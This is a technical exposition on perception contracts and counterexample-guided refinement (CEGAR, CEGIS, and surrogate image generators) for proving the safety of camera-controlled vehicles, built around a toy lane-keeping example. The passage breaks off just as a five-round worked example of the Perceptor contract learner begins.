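# Counterexample-guided refinement of perception contracts for closed-loop safety

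## The control loop, the perception contract and the safety requirement

A perception contract bounds what a learned perception module may report in each true state of the machine. Many cars, aircraft and drones now steer by camera. A neural network turns each image into an estimate of position or heading, and a controller acts on the estimate. Engineers have good tools for proving things about the controller and the physics, but very few for the network, so the contract takes the network's place in the safety proof. The machine is safe if it stays safe for every estimate the contract allows and the network keeps to the contract. Counterexample-guided refinement searches for a contract that meets both conditions by proposing one, checking it, and using each failed check to decide what to change.

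The literature is young, and much of it comes from one group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues replaced a lane-detection network with a map from states to sets of estimates, which they called an abstraction. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues introduced the name "perception contract" in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues built a loop that also searches for the lighting conditions in which an aircraft can land using a camera.

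### The loop

Time runs in steps. Write $x(t)$ for the true state at step $t$, and $e$ for the environment, meaning the outside factors that change what the camera sees without changing how the machine moves: light, fog, the angle of the sun. The perception module $h$ takes the state and the environment and returns an estimate. The dynamics $f$ take the state and the estimate and return the next state. The closed loop is

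$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), h(x(t), e)).$$

The dynamics $f$ include the controller, and the module $h$ includes the sensor, the network and any classical processing. Hsieh and colleagues studied a lane-keeping car whose state is its position and heading. For this car, $h$ consists of a camera, a lane-detecting network called LaneNet, and a curve-fitting step that computes the distance from the lane centre and the heading error. The dynamics $f$ consist of a standard steering law and a simple geometric model of how a car turns, each a few lines of code.

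The safety requirement is a set $R$ of states in which the system must remain. For the car, $R$ is the lane.

The dynamics $f$ exist as equations or code, so a verifier can reason about all their inputs at once. The perception module $h$ is a black box, so one can only run it on a chosen state and environment and record the estimate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) divides the system the same way but gives the environment a new random value at every step, whereas Hsieh and colleagues and Li and colleagues hold the environment $e$ fixed throughout a run.

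Someone also has to choose which factors to include in $e$. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) assumes that domain experts can name the dominant ones. This assumption matters because contracts don't cover omitted factors.

### Why the perception module has no specification

Verifying a component requires a precise statement of what it should do. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what that statement could be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. It is hard to see how to write one in terms of pixels, because a formula that picked out exactly the images containing a pedestrian would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, making the network unnecessary.

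Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, attribute the gap to the inputs, since no one can formally specify the distribution of images a camera might produce. They use a simulator in place of that specification, so their proofs cover exactly the cases the simulator can generate. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, build a mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound, which lets them analyse perception directly. Both approaches require an explicit model of how a state becomes an image, which is hard to write for sun on a wet road seen through a real lens.

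Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole system and leaving the learned component without an exact specification. For example, "stay in the lane" is easy to formalise even though "lane marking" is not. A perception contract turns this system-level requirement into a condition on the estimate that perception passes to the controller. The condition relates the estimate to the true state and does not refer to the image. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that a contract is therefore not an input-output specification of the network, and that tools that verify networks cannot prove that a module satisfies one. Engineers have to test whether it does, on data where they know the true state.

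### Conformance and correctness

Formally, a perception contract is a map $M$ that assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted estimates. Fix a set $X_0$ of initial states, a set $\tilde X$ of states over which to compare the module with the contract, and a set $\tilde E$ of environments. Li and colleagues ask two things of $M$:

- **Conformance.** For every $x$ in $\tilde X$ and every $e$ in $\tilde E$, the actual estimate $h(x,e)$ lies in $M(x)$.
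- **Correctness.** Replace $h$ by $M$, so that the next state may be $f(x,y)$ for any $y$ in $M(x)$. Every run of this looser system that starts in $X_0$ stays in $R$.

Conformance can be checked without the safety requirement, and correctness without the perception module. Enlarging the sets $M(x)$ can only make conformance easier and correctness harder, because the verifier must then prove safety under more bad estimates. Hsieh and colleagues describe two useless extremes. If $M(x)$ contains exactly what the module returns, conformance is perfect, but the verifier must still analyze the original opaque network. If $M(x)$ contains every conceivable estimate, conformance is also perfect, but the contract can't be used to prove safety, since a controller given arbitrary estimates can be driven anywhere.

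A single error bound for all states is usually a poor choice, because the contract has to be tight in the right places. Mitra and colleagues report that uniform bounds work in fairly stationary environments but become too restrictive as conditions vary. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) give physical reasons why error varies with the state: a camera blurs at high speed, and a laser scanner's rays reflect badly at particular angles. They split the state space into regions and bounded the error separately in each. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and on a tenth-scale racing car, this gave significantly smaller sets of possible states than a method that varied the bound with time.

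The tolerable perception error also depends on the state. A vehicle in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a large error, as Astorga and colleagues observe, but one at the edge can tolerate much less. The perception module is not guaranteed to be accurate in the states where accuracy is needed.

### A running example

A vehicle drives along a straight lane. Its state is a single number $x$, the lateral offset from the lane centre, and the requirement $R$ is $|x| \le 1$. Perception returns the estimate $x + d$, where $d$ is the perception error. At each step the controller steers away half of the estimated offset, which gives

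$$x' = x - 0.5(x + d) = 0.5x - 0.5d.$$

With perfect perception ($d = 0$) the offset halves at every step. The environment is a glare level $e$ between 0 and 1, and the error obeys

$$|d| \le 0.2 + 5e\cdot\max(0, |x| - 0.6).$$

Within 0.6 of the centre, the error is at most 0.2 regardless of glare. Further out, the bound increases by an amount proportional to the glare strength times the distance beyond 0.6.

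| Largest error $\lvert d\rvert$ | $\lvert x\rvert \le 0.6$ | $\lvert x\rvert = 0.8$ | $\lvert x\rvert = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glare, $e = 0$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Half glare, $e = 0.5$ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Full glare, $e = 1$ | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The lane is only 2 wide, so in full glare a vehicle on the right-hand edge may receive an estimate that puts it past the left-hand edge. This is a toy example, but Li and colleagues found a similar failure in their landing system. A low sun could make the runway too bright for the system to pick out its features, even when the ambient light was close to normal.

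For glare up to some level $\bar e$, we can write a conforming contract by letting $M(x)$ contain every estimate $x + d$ with $|d| \le 0.2 + 5\bar e\cdot\max(0,|x|-0.6)$. Whether this contract is also correct depends on $\bar e$.

### Why the two conditions give safety

The contract loop is the system with $M$ in place of $h$, and its reachable set $\mathrm{Reach}_M(t)$ is the set of all states it can be in at step $t$. Correctness means that $\mathrm{Reach}_M(t) \subseteq R$ for every $t$. The remaining step is to show by induction on time that the real state $x(t)$ always lies in $\mathrm{Reach}_M(t)$.

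At $t = 0$ the claim holds because both loops start in $X_0$. Suppose it holds at step $t$. By conformance, the real estimate $h(x(t),e)$ is in $M(x(t))$. The contract loop could therefore also move to the real next state $f(x(t), h(x(t),e))$, so $x(t+1)$ lies in $\mathrm{Reach}_M(t+1)$. Hence the real system never leaves $R$. The argument does not require $e$ to stay constant, so it also covers glare that comes and goes, as long as $e$ remains in $\tilde E$.

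Li and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition may look circular. The induction step applies conformance at $x(t)$, so conformance must hold at every state the real system reaches. They therefore assume that $\tilde X$ contains all the reachable states, even though the aim was to find out which states the system can reach.

They avoid this problem by allowing $\tilde X$ to be a very crude outer bound. Suppose that, in the running example, the designer knows only that walls on either side of the road keep the vehicle within $|x| \le 3$. This bound is useless as a safety guarantee but works as $\tilde X$. The designer establishes conformance over $|x| \le 3$ and runs the correctness check, which guarantees $|x| \le 1$ if it succeeds. The drawback is that the designer must test and bound the module in states the vehicle will never visit.

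Conformance on $R$ is enough, because by the time the induction uses conformance at step $t$, we already know that $x(t)$ is in $\mathrm{Reach}_M(t)$, which lies inside $R$. We therefore need no prior knowledge of the real trajectories. The argument is not circular, since an estimate at step $t$ can affect only later states. Miao and colleagues' definition likewise requires conformance only on a set that the controlled system should never leave. Geng and colleagues use the same reasoning in reverse: if the system is ever found outside its computed reachable set, the perception error must have exceeded its bound at that step or an earlier one.

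The safety argument depends on conformance, which rests on samples. Results from Miao and colleagues give some indication of how much conformance can matter. They used a contract in reverse while the vehicle was driving, working out which true states could have produced a given estimate and making the controller act on the riskiest. This prevented safety violations in 33 of the 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where they had occurred, and Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 to imperfect conformance of the map they had fitted.

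### Two ways to check correctness

The direct method is to compute reachable sets, which contain every state the contract loop can occupy after one step from $X_0$, after two steps, and so on, and to compare each set with $R$. In the running example without glare, starting anywhere in the lane, the largest possible offset after one step is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. It then falls to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and keeps shrinking towards 0.2, so every set lies inside $|x| \le 1$.

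Real systems are nonlinear and their reachable sets have complicated shapes, so a verifier computes a simpler set that contains the true one. Geng and colleagues use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval added to cover the approximation error. The overestimate compounds from step to step, so they give early time steps more weight when choosing their error bounds. The calculation also stops at some horizon and doesn't cover later times. This hardly matters for a task that ends. For example, the landing requirement of Li and colleagues is a sequence of shrinking boxes along the glide path, and it ends when the aircraft lands.

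Lane keeping has no natural end, so an inductive invariant is the better tool for it. An inductive invariant is a set $I$ that contains $X_0$ and that no step of the system leaves. If $I$ also lies inside $R$, the system is safe forever. The verifier needs to consider only a single step, checking that $f(x,y)$ is in $I$ for every state $x$ in $I$ and every estimate $y$ in $M(x)$. In the example without glare, $I$ can be the whole lane, since one step from $|x| \le 1$ always lands within 0.6. Hsieh and colleagues ran checks of this kind on C code for the controller and the vehicle model, using the program verifier CBMC. They wanted the proof to cover the code as well as the mathematics, because C programs often compute the steering law's arctangent with a different function from the one in the formula.

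Someone has to supply $I$, and a natural choice can be too strict. Astorga and colleagues describe a lane-keeping proof whose invariant required the vehicle to move closer to the centre line at every step. This is possible with perfect perception, but not with a real module near the centre, where a tiny error puts the vehicle on the wrong side of the line. The running example has the same problem. At $x = 0$ an error of 0.2 moves the vehicle to $-0.1$, and the offset is certain not to grow only when $|x| \ge 0.2$. Astorga and colleagues kept the requirement only for vehicles far enough from the centre, and could then find a contract.

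Fixing $I$ also makes the tug-of-war between conformance and correctness exact. Conformance holds when $M(x)$ contains every estimate the module can return at $x$:

$$M_{\min}(x) = \{h(x,e) : e \in \tilde E\}.$$

One-step correctness holds when $M(x)$ contains only estimates that keep the system in $I$:

$$M_{\max}(x) = \{y : f(x,y) \in I\}.$$

A contract can prove $I$ exactly when $M_{\min}(x) \subseteq M_{\max}(x)$ at every state in $I$. Any map between the two works, so the engineer looks for one simple enough for a verifier to handle. Astorga and colleagues warn that $M_{\max}$, the largest permissible contract, may be too complicated to write in any reasonable logic, and $M_{\min}$ is known only through samples.

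### Fit, check, respond

The refinement loop first fits a candidate $M$ to recorded pairs of true states and estimates, over the current states and environments. A verifier then checks correctness by one of the two methods. If the check succeeds, the loop returns the contract with the states and environments it covers. If the check fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, such as a state and an estimate that together take the system out of the invariant, or a set of initial states whose reachable set is not contained in $R$. The real system may not be able to produce that violation, since $M$ also permits estimates the perception module never returns.

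Published schemes differ in how they respond. If $M_{\min}$ fits inside $M_{\max}$ and only the candidate extends beyond it, tightening the contract is enough. If $M_{\min}$ does not fit, no contract will work, and something other than the contract must change. Dropping environments shrinks $M_{\min}$. Dropping states removes the places where $M_{\min}$ and $M_{\max}$ conflict, provided the system can be kept out of them. Redesigning the controller changes $f$, and therefore $M_{\max}$.

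## Genuine and spurious counterexamples, and the comparison with CEGAR

When a correctness check fails, the right response depends on whether the real machine could do what the verifier found.

The running example contains one violation that the vehicle could not produce and one that it could. Suppose the engineer wants one contract for every glare level and picks the simplest, a constant error bound for the whole lane. That bound has to be 2.2, because the error can be that large at the lane edge in full glare. A vehicle at the exact centre may then receive the estimate $-2.2$, and its next offset is

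$$x' = 0.5\cdot 0 - 0.5\cdot(-2.2) = 1.1,$$

which is outside the lane. The real module can't cause this. Within 0.6 of the centre its error never exceeds 0.2, so a vehicle at $x = 0$ moves by at most 0.1. The counterexample is spurious.

From $x = 1$ in full glare, the same error gives $x' = 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6$. If the module reaches its worst error there in some image, this counterexample is genuine.

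The verifier returns genuine and spurious counterexamples in the same form. Hardware verification engineers have long faced the same ambiguity, and their standard solution is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR).

### How CEGAR works

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for a violation. Circuits have too many states for this, since 500 one-bit memory cells have $2^{500}$ combinations. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, ran the search on a much smaller model and corrected that model whenever it produced a false alarm. Their method amounts to four steps:

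1. Abstract. Sort the system's states into groups. The small model can move from group A to group B whenever at least one state in A can move to at least one state in B.
2. Check. Run the model checker on the small model. If no run violates the requirement, stop, because the real system satisfies it too.
3. Test the trace. Otherwise the checker returns a sequence of groups that ends in a violation. Take the initial states in the first group, compute which states of the second group they can reach, and continue along the sequence. If any states are left at the end, the violation is real.
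4. Split. If the set of states becomes empty on the way, the trace is spurious. Divide the group where it broke off, so that the small model no longer contains the trace, and return to step 2.

Step 2 can conclude that the real system is safe because every move of the real system has a counterpart in the small model. But the small model can also behave in ways the real system cannot. For example, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If we merge green and yellow into one group called "go", the small model can move from "go" to "go" because green can move to yellow. It can therefore stay in "go" forever, which violates the requirement that the light always returns to red.

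A larger example from the same paper shows how to choose the split. Twelve states form four groups of three, and the checker returns a trace through all four groups. Real runs can reach every state in the first two groups but only state 9 in the third, and state 9 has no move into the fourth. The small model allowed the trace because it grouped state 9 with state 7, which can move into the fourth group but which no run reaches. Refinement has to separate states 7 and 9. State 8, which is neither reachable nor able to move into the fourth group, can go with either. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues proved that finding the splits that create the fewest new groups is NP-hard, so they use a quick rule that puts states like 8 with states like 7.

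In a finite system the splitting must stop, because each group contains at least one state. Refinement therefore ends with either a proof or a real violation, at least for requirements whose violations are paths or loops. The method needed three refinements on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches, which two other model checkers could not handle, and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

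### CEGAR with continuous states

Vehicles have continuous positions and speeds, so a verifier can't list their states. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues extended CEGAR to systems that combine continuous motion with discrete controller modes in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*. In one of their examples, a car drives on a road beside a canal and turns right when it touches the road's left border. The verifier checks whether the car can ever reach the canal.

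Their first model has one group per controller mode and ignores the car's motion, so it contains the trace "start, left border, canal". They test this trace by computing where the car can go, using two methods. The faster method minimises the distance between the car's possible paths and the next group in the trace. If the minimum is above zero, no path reaches that group, and they delete the move from the model. The slower method encloses all the paths in polyhedra and splits the next group into the part the car can enter and the rest.

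Some starting positions are already on the left border, so the faster method can't rule out the first move. The slower method then identifies the border states that the car can enter. The faster method finds that every path from these states avoids the canal, so the move into the canal is removed from the model. The checker then returns a longer trace, and the procedure repeats.

The finite method loses two of its guarantees here. The loop may never end, since a continuous state space can be split indefinitely. The test in step 3 can also no longer confirm that a trace is real. The enclosures are larger than the true sets of reachable states, so an empty intersection proves that a trace is spurious, but a nonempty one is inconclusive. To confirm that a trace is real, they suggest computing sets that contain only states the system can certainly reach. If even tight enclosures can't rule out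 a spurious trace, the system must pass very close to a violation, and they recommend redesigning it to gain margin.

### The contract as an abstraction of perception

In contract refinement, the contract loop plays the role of CEGAR's small model. The contract $M$ allows every estimate the module can return, and usually more, just as a group can make every move any of its members can make. Conformance corresponds to the rule that every real move has a counterpart. The correctness check is step 2. Testing a trace means checking whether the module can return the estimates in it. Splitting a group corresponds to replacing one error bound for a region of states with separate bounds for parts of it.

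Starting from the constant bound of 2.2, splitting at first works as it does in CEGAR. Giving the region $|x| \le 0.6$ its own bound of 0.2 removes the jump from 0 to 1.1. The rest of the lane still has the bound 2.2, so a vehicle just beyond 0.6 can apparently reach $0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4$. This counterexample is also spurious, because the real error there is barely above 0.2. If the band between 0.6 and 0.8 gets its own bound of 1.2, a vehicle in it can get no further than $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$, the edge of the lane. Beyond 0.8 the violations are genuine, and further splitting cannot remove them. In full glare the worst next offset is $3|x| - 1.4$, which exceeds 1 as soon as $|x|$ exceeds 0.8.

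The match with CEGAR is only partial, and the most serious difference concerns soundness. CEGAR computes its small model from the circuit or program, so the model can't omit a real move, whereas an engineer fits a contract to samples. Li and colleagues let $M(x)$ be a ball of permitted estimates. They fit its centre by ordinary regression on recorded estimates and its radius by quantile regression, which chooses the radius so that a set fraction of the samples falls inside. The contract may therefore exclude some recorded estimates by design, and it may also exclude estimates that nobody has recorded.

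A contract can cause no alarm and still be wrong. Suppose every recorded image comes from vehicles that kept within 0.6 of the centre. The fitted error bound is then 0.2, and if the engineer applies it to the whole lane, the verifier proves that the vehicle never leaves the lane. That conclusion is false in full glare, where a vehicle at $x = 1$ can jump to 1.6. CEGAR needs only its procedure for false alarms, but contract refinement also needs one for missed violations. Every time the engineer tightens the contract to remove a false alarm, the risk of a missed violation grows.

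In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a way to prove a network safe by using a smaller abstraction of it, when the network's equations are available. They merge neurons whose outputs have similar bounds and widen the constants in the next layer into intervals to cover the resulting error. The proof would show separately that the small network meets the requirement and that it allows every output the original can produce. They describe the framework as preliminary and leave its implementation and evaluation to future work. For a perception contract, the verifier supplies the first part of the proof. The second part is conformance, for which an engineer with black-box access has only statistical evidence.

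Testing a trace is also harder with a camera in the loop. CEGAR tests a trace by computing on the program text it started from. To test the jump from $x = 1$ to 1.6, someone has to produce images from the lane edge in full glare, either by rendering them in a simulator or by driving there when the glare occurs. Recorded drives help little, because a vehicle that works well is rarely at the lane edge. The test should check whether any image taken at $x$ leads to an estimate outside $M_{\max}(x)$, the set of estimates that keep the vehicle inside the invariant. Requiring an exact match with the verifier's estimate would be too strict, since a module that never returns exactly $-1.2$ may return $-1.1$, which is just as bad.

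Running the module on more images can answer this question with a yes but never with a certain no. The enclosures that Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues computed have the opposite limitation, since they can prove a trace spurious but can't prove it real. An engineer who samples a thousand images at $x = 0$ and sees no error above 0.2 has good reason to tighten the contract there, but the evidence is statistical.

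Finally, some of the responses called "refinement" in the contract literature change the claim. A CEGAR refinement makes the model more precise, but the theorem is still about the same circuit. When CEGAR finds a real violation, it stops and reports a bug. A contract loop can continue after a real violation by excluding states, or by excluding the environments in which the violation happens, as DaRePC, the loop of Li and colleagues, does. It then proves a weaker statement about the same vehicle. Redesigning the controller goes further and replaces the vehicle that the theorem is about.

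### Four causes of a counterexample

A violation can enter the proof at several points, because the verifier works with a larger collection of runs than the real system can produce. If the contract conforms, these collections are nested:

$$\text{runs in one environment} \subseteq \text{runs whose environment changes freely} \subseteq \text{runs of the contract loop} \subseteq \text{runs the verifier allows}.$$

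A failed check shows only that there is a violation in the largest collection. Its cause depends on how far inwards it survives.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slack in the reachable-set computation | No run of the contract loop reaches the violation | Split the initial states or use a more precise verifier |
| Slack in the contract | The module never returns such an estimate in that state | Tighten the contract around that state |
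| Mixing of environments | Each step can happen in some environment, but no single environment produces the whole run | Split the environments and fit a contract to each part |
| Real perception failure | One environment reproduces the whole run | Drop environments, drop states, or change the controller or the module |

It makes sense to check first for slack in the reachable-set computation, because the test needs no images. In the running example, slack can appear even without glare, when the error never exceeds 0.2 and the lane is certainly safe. Write the dynamics as $x' = x - 0.5y$, where $y$ is the estimate, and suppose that the verifier keeps one interval for $x$ and one for $y$. Starting from the whole lane, $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and $y$ between $-1.2$ and 1.2. These intervals don't record that $y$ is always within 0.2 of $x$, so the verifier combines $x = 1$ with $y = -1.2$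 and concludes that the vehicle may reach 1.6. The true maximum is 0.6. If the verifier splits the lane into halves, its bound falls to 1.1, and with quarters it falls to 0.85, which proves safety. The constant contract also produced 1.1 and 1.6 in full glare, where 1.6 was a real failure, so the cause of a violation cannot be determined from its size.

Slack in the contract causes the jump from 0 to 1.1, and the successive bounds for parts of the lane fix it.

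Mixing of environments arises because a contract pools the estimates from all the environments it covers, and the contract loop may use a different environment's estimates at every step. Suppose a perception module makes errors in low sun and in fog. Glare alone can't illustrate mixing, since full glare allows every error that weaker glare does. The module returns $x - 1.4$ in low sun when the vehicle is within 0.2 of the centre, and in fog when $x \ge 0.6$. Otherwise it is accurate. Vehicles start within 0.2 of the centre. In low sun they get no further than 0.8 before an accurate estimate brings them back, and in fog they stay within 0.2. The pooled contract, however, lets a vehicle at the centre jump to 0.7 using a low-sun error and then to $0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05$ using a fog error. Separate contracts for low sun and for fog prove both conditions safe.

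This counterexample is spurious if the environment stays fixed throughout a run, because the vehicle then can't follow it. If fog can roll in within one control step, the vehicle can follow it, and the pooled contract correctly allows it.

A real perception failure may still be harmless. In full glare, the module would cause the jump from $x = 1$ to 1.6, but a vehicle that starts within 0.6 of the centre never reaches $x = 1$, since its largest offset after one step is $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$ and this maximum keeps shrinking. An inductive-invariant check covers single steps without their history, so it will still report this failure if the proposed invariant is the whole lane. The state $x = 1$ is then like state 7 in the twelve-state example, which has a real transition towards the violation but is unreachable. The remedy is a smaller invariant. A reachable-set computation that starts from the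 initial states avoids the problem if its enclosures are tight enough to exclude $x = 1$.

### CEGIS and the search for a contract

Contract refinement also resembles counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which is distinct from CEGAR and comes from work on writing programs automatically. CEGIS searches for an object, such as a program or an invariant, that works for all inputs. A learner proposes a candidate that works on a finite list of examples, and a verifier searches all inputs for one on which the candidate fails. If the verifier finds one, the input joins the list and the learner tries again. The loop succeeds when the verifier finds no such input, and it fails when no candidate the learner can propose fits the list.

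In CEGAR, the small model stands for an existing system, so a violation in the model may not occur in the system, and step 3 checks whether it does. CEGIS has no such check for spurious counterexamples, because the candidate itself is being tested and an input on which it fails is always a good reason to reject it.

With a fixed invariant $I$, the search for a contract $M$ has the form of CEGIS. Each candidate $M$ must contain the positive examples, which are recorded pairs of a true state and an estimate. It must exclude the negative examples, which are pairs supplied by the verifier for which the next state $f(x,y)$ falls outside $I$. In the running example with the whole lane as $I$, the constant contract fails on the pair (0, $-2.2$), and the learner's next candidate excludes that pair. Perceptor, Astorga and colleagues' tool for learning contracts, takes this approach.

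The pair (1, $-1.2$) is different. The verifier marks it as negative because it takes the vehicle to 1.6. If the engineer has also recorded an image at the lane edge in full glare for which the module returned $-1.2$, the pair is positive as well. In CEGIS, a genuine counterexample appears as a pair with both labels, which means that $M_{\min}$ does not fit inside $M_{\max}$. Without that recorded image, the learner excludes the pair and may succeed with a contract that the real module violates. CEGIS has no step for collecting the image, so the engineer needs to test each counterexample on the real system before acting on it, as in CEGAR.

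### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Much of the difficulty comes from having no formula for the camera. Several recent verification methods supply one by training a second neural network to generate the image that the camera would see in a given state. The generator, the perception network and the controller then form one function that a verifier can bound, and the closed loop built from them is called the surrogate system. If the generator also takes inputs for conditions such as lighting, the perception network's estimates from all the images the generator can produce in state $x$ form a set, which serves as a contract for the surrogate without any fitting.

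When the generator is known, simulation can test a counterexample. The test fixes an initial state and the generator's other inputs, runs the surrogate for as many steps as the requirement covers, and checks whether it violates the requirement. Apart from rounding error, each run gives a definite answer. One violating run is enough to show that a cell of initial states (a small box in the state space) contains a violation, but the verifier still has to bound the whole cell to rule violations out, because a run without one covers only a single initial state and choice of inputs.

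*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator whose only input is the state, and controllers that map images to actions without an intermediate estimate. It distinguishes two reasons why the verifier can't decide a cell. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe initial states, so no bound on the whole cell can settle it. A loose cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but the verifier's enclosure is too wide to show which. In the terms used above, a mixed cell contains genuine counterexamples, and a loose cell that is safe contains only spurious ones.

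To tell mixed cells from loose ones with little computation, they simulate 1,000 runs of the surrogate and fit a statistical model that predicts the safety margin from the initial state. If the predicted margin changes sign within an undecided cell, they treat the cell as mixed and cut it across the predicted boundary. Otherwise, they treat it as loose. The prediction only decides where to cut and what to check next. The verifier gives every verdict, so a bad prediction wastes time but doesn't make a certificate wrong.

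To find where the slack in loose cells came from, they compared the verifier's enclosure with one that bounded the action almost exactly and over-approximated only the motion. On average, the generator and controller accounted for 67% to 78% of the excess width, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% to 96% on the largest cells. A wide cell produces a wide range of images, which the verifier turns into a wide range of actions. They therefore choose each cut by its effect on the controller. For each state variable, they try halving the cell along that variable, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and add up the differences over time between the controller's actions in the two runs. They then cut along the variable with the largest total.

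This rule matters most for variables that the camera can't see. In CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's velocity hardly affects whether the pole stays up, but it moves the cart, which changes every later image. Within 800 seconds, cutting along all four variables at once left 21.88% of the initial states undecided, and the action-based rule left 8.18%. A rule that always cut along the variable with the most effect on the safety margin left 63.36%, because it almost never cut along the velocity. On two benchmarks with two state variables, the action-based rule did about as well as the best alternative. On a braking task with four variables, it did better than the others but still left 55.55% undecided.

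Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, let the generator vary the scene as well. Its extra inputs stand for physical quantities. For colour images of an emergency-braking task, the extra input is the height of the sun. They divide the initial distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and work through the cells one at a time:

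- Falsification comes first because it is cheapest. They simulate thousands of runs from each cell, recheck any collision in higher-precision arithmetic, and mark the cell unsafe if the collision stands.
- Forward analysis encloses the states the car can reach from the cell, step by step. If the result is too loose, they adjust the approximation and split the cell into smaller ones.
- Symbolic analysis treats several steps as a single expression, which preserves relations between steps that forward analysis loses.
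- Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes the states that could lead to it in the time remaining. If these don't overlap with the forward enclosure at some intermediate step, the cell is safe.

Akinwande and colleagues tried the procedure on a greyscale version of the task with a generator from earlier work. The previous best verifier had left 3,868 cells undecided. The new procedure decided every cell, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe. Only one of the unsafe cells was new, so the other 3,867 undecided cells had contained no genuine counterexample and had been left undecided because of the earlier verifier's slack. Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe, while symbolic analysis proved only 3. Removing the slack took a lot of computation, with about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours spent on the cells that the earlier verifier had failed to decide. On the colour version,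 they had decided just over 80% of the cells after 550 GPU-hours, using a simpler perception network than the one released with the benchmark.

Their surrogate also mixes environments. They collected the training images with the sun at a fixed height throughout each drive, but in the verified system the height can change at every step, twenty times a second. A proof of safety still covers a steady sun, because it covers every sequence of heights. However, a collision that happens only if the sun jumps up and down would be a genuine counterexample for the surrogate but a spurious one for the real system.

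The remaining gap is between the generator and the camera. Geng, Li and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the surrogate loop. They found that surrogate runs differed from runs with the original images by less than 1% of the range of the state on three benchmarks and by 4.45% on the braking task, but they measured only a sample of runs and did not bound the worst case. Akinwande and colleagues likewise report that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. Their complete result on the greyscale task is for the older generator, whose images scored 0.449 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. Their own greyscale generator scored 0.713. Both groups also took their training images for driving from a simulator, and those images differ from what a camera on a real road would record.

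The gap between the surrogate and the real loop affects proofs more than violations. An engineer can replay a collision found in the surrogate with the simulator's own images or, with more difficulty, on a test track, and discard it if it doesn't recur. A proof of safety can't be checked by replay because it covers infinitely many runs. Extending the proof to the real loop would require a bound on how far that loop can drift from the surrogate, which Geng, Li and colleagues leave to future work.

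## Tightening the contract until an invariant holds

If the module never returns the estimate in a counterexample, the engineer can tighten the contract without changing the vehicle. Astorga and colleagues built Perceptor to automate this step. It searches for a contract while keeping the controller, invariant, environments and states fixed.

### What Perceptor checks

Perceptor starts with a controller already proved safe under perfect perception, the invariant used in that proof, and images taken in known states. Astorga and colleagues run the perception module on each image and pair its estimate with the true values. They then use Gurobi, an optimisation solver, to check whether the invariant still holds when the controller acts on that estimate. They label the pair positive if it does and negative otherwise.

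The contract must contain every positive pair. It must also preserve the invariant for every pair it admits, including the infinitely many that no image has produced. Write $p$ for the true values, $\hat p$ for the estimate and $C(p,\hat p)$ for the statement that the contract admits the pair. Gurobi checks whether the following formula holds for all values of its variables:

$$\bigl(C(p,\hat p)\wedge \mathrm{Inv}(\mathrm{sys},p,u,\ell,s)\wedge T(s,\hat p,s',u')\bigr)\Rightarrow \mathrm{Inv}(\mathrm{env},p,u',\ell,s').$$

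Here $u$ is the current steering command, $s$ is the controller's memory, and $\ell$ stands for variables that the controller doesn't perceive, such as the wetness of the road. The controller's program $T$ turns the estimate into a new command $u'$ and a new memory $s'$. The labels "sys" and "env" mark whether the controller or the vehicle moves next. For every pair of true values $p$ and estimate $\hat p$ that the contract admits, the formula requires that if the invariant holds in a situation with true values $p$, it still holds for the true values after the controller acts on $\hat p$.

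Gurobi searches for values that satisfy the left-hand side but violate the right-hand side. If it finds any, Perceptor keeps only the pair $(p,\hat p)$, labels it negative and gives it to the learner.

A contract can reject an estimate that happened to do no harm, because the formula covers every value of the unseen variables. In one simulated image, a car in the right-hand lane of three is close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. The lane-detection network finds only two lanes, so the car appears to be in the left one and the controller holds its course. This preserves the invariant at low speed but not at higher speed, and the contract rejects the estimate in both cases.

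### Five rounds on the running example

Perceptor's learner builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that each compare one quantity with a threshold. It keeps splitting until all the examples at the end of each branch have the same label, whereas ordinary tree learners stop when most do. The resulting contract contains every positive example and no known negative ones.

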